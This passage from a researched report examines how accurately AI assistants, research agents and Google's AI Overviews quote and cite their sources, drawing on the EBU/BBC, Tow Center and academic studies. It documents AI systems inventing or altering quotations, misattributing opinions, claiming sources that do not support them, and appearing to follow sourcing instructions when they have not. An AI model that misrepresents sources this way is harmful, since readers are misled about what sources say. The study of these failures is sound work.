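Agents also change the words inside quotation marks, as journalists have found in AI answers about the news. Some changes are harmless, such as correcting grammar or replacing a pronoun with a name. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) distinguishes quotations with such changes from "contextomized" ones, whose meaning has changed. An exact-match search cannot make that distinction, because it flags a quotation with a corrected comma but not the dulaglutide quotation.

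The instructions models receive seem to heavily affect how often models alter quotations. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had models extract parents' concerns from interview transcripts, each with a quotation. The prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but did not require exact copying. 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's matched the transcript. Ignoring punctuation raised both figures to 59.4%. The test used just ten transcripts.

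GPT-5.4 did far better when explicitly told to copy. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation from medical guidelines. GPT-5.4 attached a genuine quotation to 98.3% of its claims. Some small models did worse, and only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations were genuine.

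Genuine quotations often did not fully support the claims beside them. Claude Opus 5 provided a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the fully supported share was 75.6%. Most of the quotations that fell short supported part of the claim, and support for the rest was usually elsewhere in the guideline. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims were therefore faithful to the source, but a reader could not have confirmed that from the quotations it provided.

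The study's check that quotations are genuine allows an ellipsis in the middle, and its AI judge receives only the question, the claim and the quotations. If a model had cut a qualification out of a quotation, neither step would have caught it.

### Damage over repeated edits

In the cases above, the model handles the source once, but agents often rework the same material several times, from page to notes to draft, and each rewrite can change it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such changes add up when a model edits a document repeatedly.

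In their method, a model receives a real document and an instruction that can be undone, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives the reverse instruction, to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If both edits were perfect, the result would match the original, so the method needs no separate correct answer to compare against. The researchers chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, for documents from 52 fields.

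A separate program for each field scored how much of the original was preserved. The recipe program compared ingredients, quantities and steps, so it penalized a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter but not one from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
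| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |

Most round trips by the strong models were close to perfect, but a few lost 10 points or more, and those few accounted for roughly 80% of the total loss. Someone checking a sample of edits could easily miss them. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice from the document's length, while the strongest models mostly left the content in place but changed it.

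Scores fell more on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from the model's input raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered the score to 68.3.

Microsoft's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial products can add checks between steps. The tests also used a basic set of tools. A research agent seldom makes 20 demanding edits to one document, and writing notes is a different task from reorganizing a ledger. The scores therefore don't predict how many facts an agent will get wrong, but they do show that even a strong model can change a document's content during an edit meant to preserve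 it. An agent that changes its notes in this way will still cite the original page.

### When an omission misleads

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is not in itself an error. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that how much a summary removes matters less than whether readers can recover it. For a cited claim, that standard is too easy to meet. Readers can follow the link to find the asthma drug's six-month result, but someone who reads only that the drug "cut attacks by 12%" has no reason to look for a time limit.

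The reader's conclusion is a better place to start. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, even if each statement is true. The judge that Singha Roy and colleagues used applies a similar standard: whether an omission changes the claim's central takeaway. In practice, a checker can apply the idea in four steps:

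1. Write down what the reader would conclude from the claim, given the question they asked.
2. Search the source for anything that limits whom the result covers, how large, lasting or certain it is, or that points the other way.
3. Add what you find to the claim in as few words as possible.
4. If the reader would now reach a different conclusion or make a different decision, the omission was misleading.

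| Reader's question | What the answer left out | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Should I take the asthma drug for years? | The effect was gone at six months. | Yes |
| Should I take the asthma drug for years? | The trial had 200 participants. | Probably not |
| Would dulaglutide help a teenager lose weight? | It had no effect on BMI. | Yes |
| Would dulaglutide lower a teenager's blood sugar? | It had no effect on BMI. | No |
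| Would dulaglutide lower a teenager's blood sugar? | The trial lasted 26 weeks. | Only if the reader is planning for longer |

Lack of space rarely justifies an omission that fails this test, because the missing words are usually few. For example, adding "but the effect was gone at six months" to "cut attacks by 12%" takes only eight words.

The fourth step calls for judgment, and careful people disagree. In the study of copied summaries, at least one annotator marked 149 summaries as misleading, but both marked only 79. In the smoothing study, the two annotators gave the same score to 58% of claims and scores within one point of each other to 96%. Having two people apply the test separately is worthwhile for a report with serious consequences.

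Another option is to learn from what experts choose to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI summaries of patient records, where evaluations have found omissions to be the most common failure. The researchers trained a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include. The model then flags any of those sentences that the AI summary does not cover, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents per summary. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a language model simply prompted to judge importance. The approach needs many expert summaries of the same kind of document. Hospitals have these, but someone checking an agent's report on a new topic usually does not.

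## Journalists' checks of AI answers against their own reporting

Journalists are well placed to check how AI assistants report the news. They know their own organization's stories, and often the events behind them, so they can more easily notice what an answer leaves out. The largest such check is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The BBC led the research, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

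### How the broadcasters tested the assistants

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 core questions. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the researchers did not choose them to be difficult. The study left out Google's AI-written search summaries, which often did not appear for current news questions.

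Every prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally try to block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to the news than usual.

A total of 271 journalists then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** The facts are right, and any quotation has the source's exact words and the right speaker.
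- **Sourcing:** The cited sources support the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** The reader can tell which statements are opinions and whose they are.
- **Editorialization:** The answer does not add judgments that a reader would take to be the broadcaster's.
- **Context:** A reader who is not an expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

For each criterion, the journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams at each broadcaster then reviewed every significant issue to confirm that clear evidence supported it. This review would have removed some unfair ratings, but it could catch few of the errors that the journalists had missed.

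### Results by assistant

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows how often each assistant's answers had a significant issue.

| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of them | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
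| Direct quotations | 11% | 4% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialization | 4% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 6% |

The quotation percentages cover only answers that contained a quotation, and the editorialization percentages cover only answers that referred to the broadcaster's content. The EBU combines facts and quotations into a single accuracy figure, which is 20% overall.

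Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors but by far the most sourcing problems. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited information to a news organization without a link that could confirm it. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini repeatedly credited its explanation to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. Excluding Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%, and the share with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%.

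Copilot struggled to provide context. Its answers were the shortest, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this left too little room to explain complex issues.

The 45% figure includes answers that gave no links and answers that were correct but too brief, so it doesn't measure how often the assistants misreported their sources, although the EBU presents it that way in the headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The accuracy figure is also too broad, because it includes answers that correctly reported an outdated source. For example, Copilot told CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. A 2023 CBC story had reported this, but Sweden joined in 2024.

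The answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content give a better estimate of how often assistants misreport their sources. Of these, 15% misrepresented that content with a significant error in the facts or quotations. This figure is probably somewhat low because it excludes missing context and opinions wrongly credited to the broadcaster.

### Altered and invented quotations

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations and another 28% had a lesser one. Gemini did worst. Of its 290 answers with quotations, 20% had a significant problem and only 34% had none. These rates are per answer, so the rate per quotation may be lower.

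In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity included two quotations, credited to the Unite union and the city council, that BBC journalists could not find in the cited pages or anywhere else. In a third quotation, it changed the union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

That change softens the tone but keeps the main point, while others change the meaning. A page from the German broadcaster ZDF quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity changed this to say that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a statement about the EU's rules into a judgment about Türkiye.

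AI answers can also attribute an accurate quote to the wrong person. ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The page it cited, from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, so searching the page for the exact quote would not reveal the error.

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's radio segments: "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" ("it's not a Nazi hello, no, no"). Radio France's transcript has "c'était pas un « coucou nazi »", in the past tense and without the last two words. A search for the quotation would catch this error but not the more important one, which is that Gemini did not mention that the segment was satire. Gemini's link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*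 that contained none of the information in the answer. Radio France's journalist recognized the program, but a reader who followed the link could not have learned that it was satire.

Newer models can copy text more reliably when instructed to, as GPT-5.4 did with medical guidelines. But people who ask a chatbot about the news rarely give such an instruction, and the broadcasters did not give one either.

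### Other changes to the source

The researchers also published a guide to the errors they found, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It divides the errors into about 35 types and gives real examples, including these four.

| Type of error | AI answer | What the source reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of fidelity to sources | US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". (Gemini) | The tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. |
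| Inaccurate scope | There had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe". (ChatGPT) | There had been seven cases in the UK alone. |
| Failure of reasoning | According to the Georgian public broadcaster's website, Musk did not make a Nazi salute. (Perplexity) | The website had no information on the subject. |
| Omitted detail | Climate change intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. (ChatGPT) | Researchers had enough data to study 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. |

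The first two are unfaithful summaries. In the tariff answer, Gemini named the right countries and drug but changed how they were related, so a check for matching keywords would miss the error.

In the Georgian case, Perplexity treated a lack of coverage as a denial and attributed the denial to the broadcaster. The same mistake could do more damage when a search misses existing coverage, because the agent could then report that a broadcaster had denied a story it had confirmed. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP and Germany's ZDF both found assistants claiming that they had published nothing on a topic they had covered.

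The answer about extreme weather comes closest to selective quotation. Both of its numbers are in the source, but together they suggest that climate change intensified 11% of the events, when the share was 86% among the events researchers could study.

Several broadcasters also complained that assistants attributed other people's opinions to them. Copilot attributed a finding about climate change and forest fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", ZDF's news service, when it came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini included SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, although SVT had only reported on the criticism. An AI judge could easily miss these misattributions, because the cited page may well contain the opinion.

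### Changes since the BBC's first test

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the BBC's portion of the later one.

| Significant issues in BBC ratings | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
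| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The gain in accuracy came from Gemini and Copilot. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems stayed about the same, at 47%, while the rates for the other three assistants fell to between 10% and 15%.

Some of the improvement may come from easier questions. To coordinate 22 organizations, the researchers had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants answer less reliably. But the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which would tend to make the second round's results worse. It is unclear from the data which difference had the larger effect.

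### The Tow Center's test of attribution

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the narrower skill of identifying the article an excerpt came from. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied one excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. When they searched for the same excerpts on Google, the original article always appeared in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review published the study in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

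The researchers checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and web address. Together the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version answered 37% incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Only Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

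Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, which cost $20 and $40 a month, gave more correct answers than the same companies' free versions. They also gave more wrong answers, because they declined fewer queries.

Some of the errors were broken links. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it often invented an address even when it had identified the right article. A few months later, the broadcasters also found a handful of invented links in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Checking that a link works is therefore still worthwhile.

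Newspapers often license their stories to sites such as Yahoo News, and the tools sometimes made the error of citing those copies instead of the original articles. Perplexity Pro did this for three of ten articles from the *Texas Tribune*, even though the newspaper had a partnership with Perplexity. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler (the program that collects pages for it).

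A licensed copy usually has the same text as the original, so it supports a claim equally well. Citing the copy mainly harms the original publisher, which loses credit and visitors. An agent that cites both the original and a copy can also mislead readers into counting one source as two. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed the opposite error in the EBU study, where Perplexity credited RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies.

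### Weighing the evidence

The journalists' knowledge is the main strength of the broadcasters' study. They could tell that a radio segment was satire or that a better article was available, which an AI judge could not detect by comparing an answer with the cited page. They were also thorough, and reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

The journalists also worked for organizations with a stake in the outcome. The EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act against AI companies, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The broadcasters also worry about their reputations, since 42% of UK adults in a BBC survey said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder for journalists to favor one over another, but they could still be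 strict with all four.

Journalists could apply the criteria more or less strictly. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", and RTVE objected because its source suggested that he lacked "preparation", a difference many readers would consider small. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU acknowledges that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain part of that range. Language may explain another part, because the assistants were more likely to provide links when they answered in English. The EBU does not report how often two journalists would have given the same answer the same rating.

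The journalists also did not rate any answers written by people. Peters and Chin-Yee had medical experts' summaries to compare with the models' summaries, so they could show that the models overgeneralized more. Without a similar comparison, it is hard to judge how much higher 45% is than the rate for, say, a reporter summarizing another newsroom's story.

The request to use the broadcaster's own sources probably made Gemini look worse. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded to it by writing "according to" the broadcaster without finding anything to link to. This might happen less often when a question doesn't name a source. But people do tell research agents to use particular sources, and Gemini's answers show that an agent can appear to follow that instruction when it hasn't.

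The Tow Center's ratings required less judgment, because a web address either leads to the right article or does not. But the test asked tools to identify the source of a pasted paragraph, which few people ask them to do. It did not measure whether a tool could report an article's contents correctly. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they acknowledge that repeating a query would probably produce different answers.

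### Company replies and newer checks

The Tow Center contacted all the companies whose tools it had tested. OpenAI and Microsoft replied, but neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI told Columbia Journalism Review that it had worked with partners "to improve in-line citation accuracy" and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. The EBU's report contains no replies from the companies.

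The EBU hoped to continue its research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared by December 2026. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures from October 2025. The same article reports that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

The nearest thing to an update is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026 by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 questions by hand, comparing them with answers Full Fact had prepared. The test therefore measures accuracy more than fidelity to a cited page, and its results are not comparable with the EBU's percentages.

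Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. But several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, much as ChatGPT had presented the UK's bird flu cases as Europe's. They also sometimes presented outdated information as current, and were inconsistent in how clearly they credited their sources. In a few cases, a chatbot's answer to the same question changed materially over time or with the wording, so a single check may not show how the chatbot will answer the next day.

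## Large-scale measurements of Google's AI Overviews

The broadcasters' study left out AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 2.5 billion people a month use Google Search, so Overviews may well be the most widely read AI answers with links. Two academic teams have measured how well the linked pages support the summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0% of claims were inconsistent with the cited pages. Five months later, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the cited pages failed to support about 43% of cited statements. The difference is probably due more to the studies' methods than to any change in the product.

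### Trending searches in spring 2026

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists popular and rising searches. Over 40 days in March and April, their automated browser ran 55,393 searches from Virginia, each with no browsing history, and recorded 7,583 Overviews. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a word such as "how" or "is", compared with 9.5% of other queries.

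The median Overview linked to eight pages. The researchers downloaded the text of the linked pages and used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, to split the Overviews into single claims and then compare the claims with the pages. The model gave each of the 98,020 claims it could check one of five labels.

| Label | Claim in the Overview | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
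|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical running time | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
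| Omitted | Tickets for Coachella 2026 are available on AXS. | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Clear and Vague claims count as consistent, and the other three labels make up the 11.0%. "Omitted" means that no cited page mentions the claim, not that the Overview left out context. None of the five labels would identify the problem if an Overview reported the asthma drug's 12% cut in attacks but left out the six months.

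The inconsistent claims vary in seriousness. In the Artemis example, the Overview described a flyby as an orbit, although a page it cited explicitly ruled out an orbit. The Coachella claim may well be accurate, even though it is unfaithful to its source. The Vague label is lenient. A page about the 2025 ceremony does not establish when the 2026 ceremony ends, so a strict judge would probably reject the claim. Counting every Vague claim as inconsistent would raise the inconsistency rate to 15.4%.

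Errors were spread across many Overviews. Of those the researchers could check, 41.9% had no inconsistent claims and 2.7% had more inconsistent claims than consistent ones.

The 11.0% probably includes many false alarms. The researchers did not read pages on sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which made up about 14% of the links. If an Overview took a fact from a video, the fact would usually count as Omitted. Of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 5,658 came from Overviews that cited at least one of these unread pages. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the overall rate would fall to 5.3%.

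Pages that change quickly caused more false alarms. Only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category were consistent, mainly because people had searched for the weather. Google takes temperatures from a live feed, and the forecast had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited page.

When the same query produced an Overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%.

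### Health questions in September 2026

Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. An Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. They treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, because Google attaches links at that level. They used HallOumi, a classifier that checks claims against documents, to test each factual sentence against the pages attached to its statement. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.

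| Type of statement | Number | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited and unsupported | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Cited, but a page was unreadable and the others gave no support | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The support rate, calculated from only the first two rows, is 47.1%. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, and the researchers' correction for its errors raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

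The corrected figure still leaves out factual statements with no citation. Citation recall, as Liu and colleagues defined it in 2023, would count those as failures. By that measure, the cited pages supported roughly 40% of the statements that needed a source, excluding statements whose cited pages were unreadable.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it. A parent would reasonably assume that it came from the medical sites linked beside it.

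Overall, 9.4% of Overviews had no links, and 17.6% of those for high-risk questions, which include possible emergencies, had none. Long questions account for much of this. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares were 5.8% overall and 7.5% for high-risk questions.

### Why the two rates differ

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Xu's team got a lower error rate because it used simpler questions and a different AI judge. The studies also differ in several other ways.

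| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending US searches, about half on sports | Health questions |
| Median length | 4 words, for searches with an Overview | 31 words |
| Dates (2026) | 13 March to 21 April | 16 to 18 September |
| AI judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi-8B |
| Unit judged | Single claims, excluding advice | Sentences, grouped by paragraph or bullet point |
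| Unreadable pages | Ignored, but their claims still count | Statement set aside if no readable page supports it |
| Pages checked | All pages the Overview cites | Only pages attached to the statement |

Health had the highest share of consistent claims in Xu's study, at 94.8%. The figure comes from only 74 Overviews, and a trending health search may be very different from a patient's description of symptoms. Still, the result gives no reason to think that health topics produce worse citations.

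When Agnoli and colleagues kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, the uncorrected support rate rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. It was 52.2% for the questions with the fewest grading criteria and 46.3% for those with the most. These differences are much smaller than the gap between the studies, but question length could still help explain that gap, because even a 30-word question about symptoms is far longer than a typical search.

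In a third measurement, Oumi, the start-up that developed HallOumi, tested Overviews at the request of *The New York Times* with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Early in 2026, the cited sources supported 67% of the claims. Short questions outside medicine can therefore also produce a high error rate. However, Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its checker finds problems.

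**Date.** Oumi had run the same test in October 2025, before Google moved Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% between October and February, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* article. Another change between April and September could therefore explain part of the gap, and neither academic team repeated its test. But Oumi's second test, only weeks before Xu's began, found an error rate three times as high, so different questions and methods can evidently produce a large gap even between tests run close together.

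**Unreadable pages.** The two studies handle these pages differently, but the difference works in the wrong direction to explain the gap. Xu's method counts a claim against Google when its only support is on an unread page, while Agnoli's sets such a statement aside. Agnoli's rule also favors Google because it keeps a statement with an unread page if another page supports it. Even if all 2,618 statements set aside in Agnoli's study had support, its uncorrected support rate would rise only to 56%.

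The HallOumi classifier's strictness explains some of the gap, since correcting for it adds almost ten percentage points to the support rate. But human coders who read a sample of 100 statements also found 33 of them unsupported. Even at the top of the confidence interval for the corrected support rate, about 31% of statements would lack support, nearly three times Xu's rate.

**Size and type of claim.** A sentence with several facts can fail because of one of them. As with whole responses in FACTS Grounding, small error rates add up. If each fact had an independent 89% chance of support, a sentence with three facts would have about a 70% chance of full support. HallOumi also checked for support within a single stretch of a single page, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail. The rule that a statement passes if half of its sentences pass makes failure less likely.

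Xu's team also told Grok to leave out advice and instructions when it listed the claims, so Grok probably would not have counted "Keep the child awake." Health answers contain a lot of advice, which may be one reason Health did so well in Xu's study.

Xu's judge could find support for a claim on any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli's could use only the pages attached to the statement. Suppose an Overview about the asthma drug cites page A about the trial, page B with a pharmacy's price list, and page C about a different drug in children. If a statement about the trial is attached only to page B, Xu's judge could still find support for it on page A, but Agnoli's could not.

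| Statement | Attached page | Page with the fact | Result with attached page | Result with all cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cut attacks by 12%. | A | A | Supported | Supported |
| The effect was gone at six months. | C | A | Unsupported | Supported |
| It costs $40 a month. | A | B | Unsupported | Supported |
| It also works in children. | C | None | Unsupported | Unsupported |

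The support rate is 25% when each statement is checked against only the pages attached to it, and 75% when it is checked against all the cited pages. The statements about the six months and the price are misattributed, because a reader who follows their links will not find the facts there. Checking all the pages together hides both errors. It also lets a statement with no link pass if any cited page contains it, and the median of eight pages per Overview gives many chances for a match.

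Pooling the pages is a reasonable way to check whether an Overview contains material from outside its sources, but it cannot show whether a reader could confirm a particular claim by clicking its link. Xu's instructions did guard against some mix-ups by telling Grok to reject a claim that attributed one thing's number or date to another. A judge following them should reject the claim that the asthma trial had 900 children, even though page C contains that number.

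The choice of pages, the size of the claims, the kind of question and the classifier are probably all important causes of the gap, but neither study shows how much each contributes. Both teams released their data, so other researchers could check Agnoli's Overviews against all of their cited pages, or split them into single claims, and see how far the error rate falls.

### Source quality, fidelity and accuracy

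Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility was largely independent of how faithfully AI Overviews reported it, which suggests that linking to better websites would do little to reduce unsupported claims. They measured credibility with a score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters, for example, scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4.

Health, for example, had the highest fidelity, but four other topics had more credible sources. Shopping and Technology sources had similar credibility scores (0.62 and 0.63), yet 85.9% of Shopping claims were consistent, compared with 89.4% for Technology, after the researchers removed searches that depended on live data. The credibility score applies to entire websites and covers only 60% of the links, so it could miss a connection between a page's quality and how well an Overview reports it.

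In Oumi's test, some AI Overviews gave wrong answers despite linking to good sources. One question asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The Overview reported no record of his induction, although it linked to the organization's own website, which listed Ma among its members. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar mistake about the rivers near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The Overview used a suitable tourism site but named the Neuse, instead of the Little River, as the river west of the city.

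Other errors involved weak sources. One Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. But overall, weak sources were not much more common in wrong answers. Overviews cited Facebook 7% of the time when they were wrong and 5% when they were right.

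The two academic studies differ on whether Overviews use better sources than ordinary search results. Xu's team found that they do, with an average credibility of 0.73 for sources in Overviews and 0.61 for the first page of results. Agnoli's team found that pages cited in Overviews did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author. The two teams used different comparisons, as Xu's first-page results included many social media and video links, which lower the average, while Agnoli's excluded videos and covered health, where Google's ranking favors hospitals and government agencies.

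Agnoli and colleagues also asked whether Overviews with better-supported statements were more accurate. They had GPT-4.1 grade each Overview on the physicians' criteria and compared the scores with the support rates. There was almost no correlation, either overall (0.01) or among the shorter questions (0.06). Overviews with no links scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, about the same as those with links (39.2%).

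One possible reason is that Gemini often answers from what it learned in training and then finds pages to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that the pages may be out of date or may not reflect medical consensus, so an answer could repeat them faithfully and still be wrong. They could not tell which explanation was right, but comparing Gemini's answers with and without search would help.

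The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The physicians' criteria reward an answer for including particular information, and 89% of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content. An Overview whose links support every sentence can still lose points for omitting a warning. Errors by the two AI judges would also tend to hide any real relationship.

These results still give readers reason to check claims individually, because neither a link to a respected hospital nor a correct answer shows that the linked page supports what the Overview says. Greater accuracy may not fix this. In Oumi's tests, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91% when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2, but the links became less likely to support them fully.

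Supported statements also don't guarantee a safe answer. For 2,065 of the health questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews contained one. One such claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

### Google's response

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to either academic study, but it disputed Oumi's. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told *The New York Times* that the analysis had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for.

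Wrong answers in SimpleQA would affect Oumi's accuracy figures, though perhaps not by much. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google produced. The 67% support rate does not depend on the answer key, because it comes from comparing each claim with the cited source. Google's point about unusual questions is stronger. It also applies to Agnoli's study, which acknowledges that HealthBench questions are longer than typical searches. It applies less to Xu's study, which used trending Google searches, although these overrepresent sports and news.

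Google has written that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on search results. Its own published test of Gemini 3 found wrong information 28% of the time, and the company told the *Times* that Overviews are more accurate than the model on its own. Greater accuracy would reveal little about whether the links support the text. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader points out that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified data even on accuracy.

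In November 2026, Google published a document on attribution and factuality in its AI search features. The document explains how Google chooses which links to show, according to *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026).

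## Audits of the reports that deep research agents write

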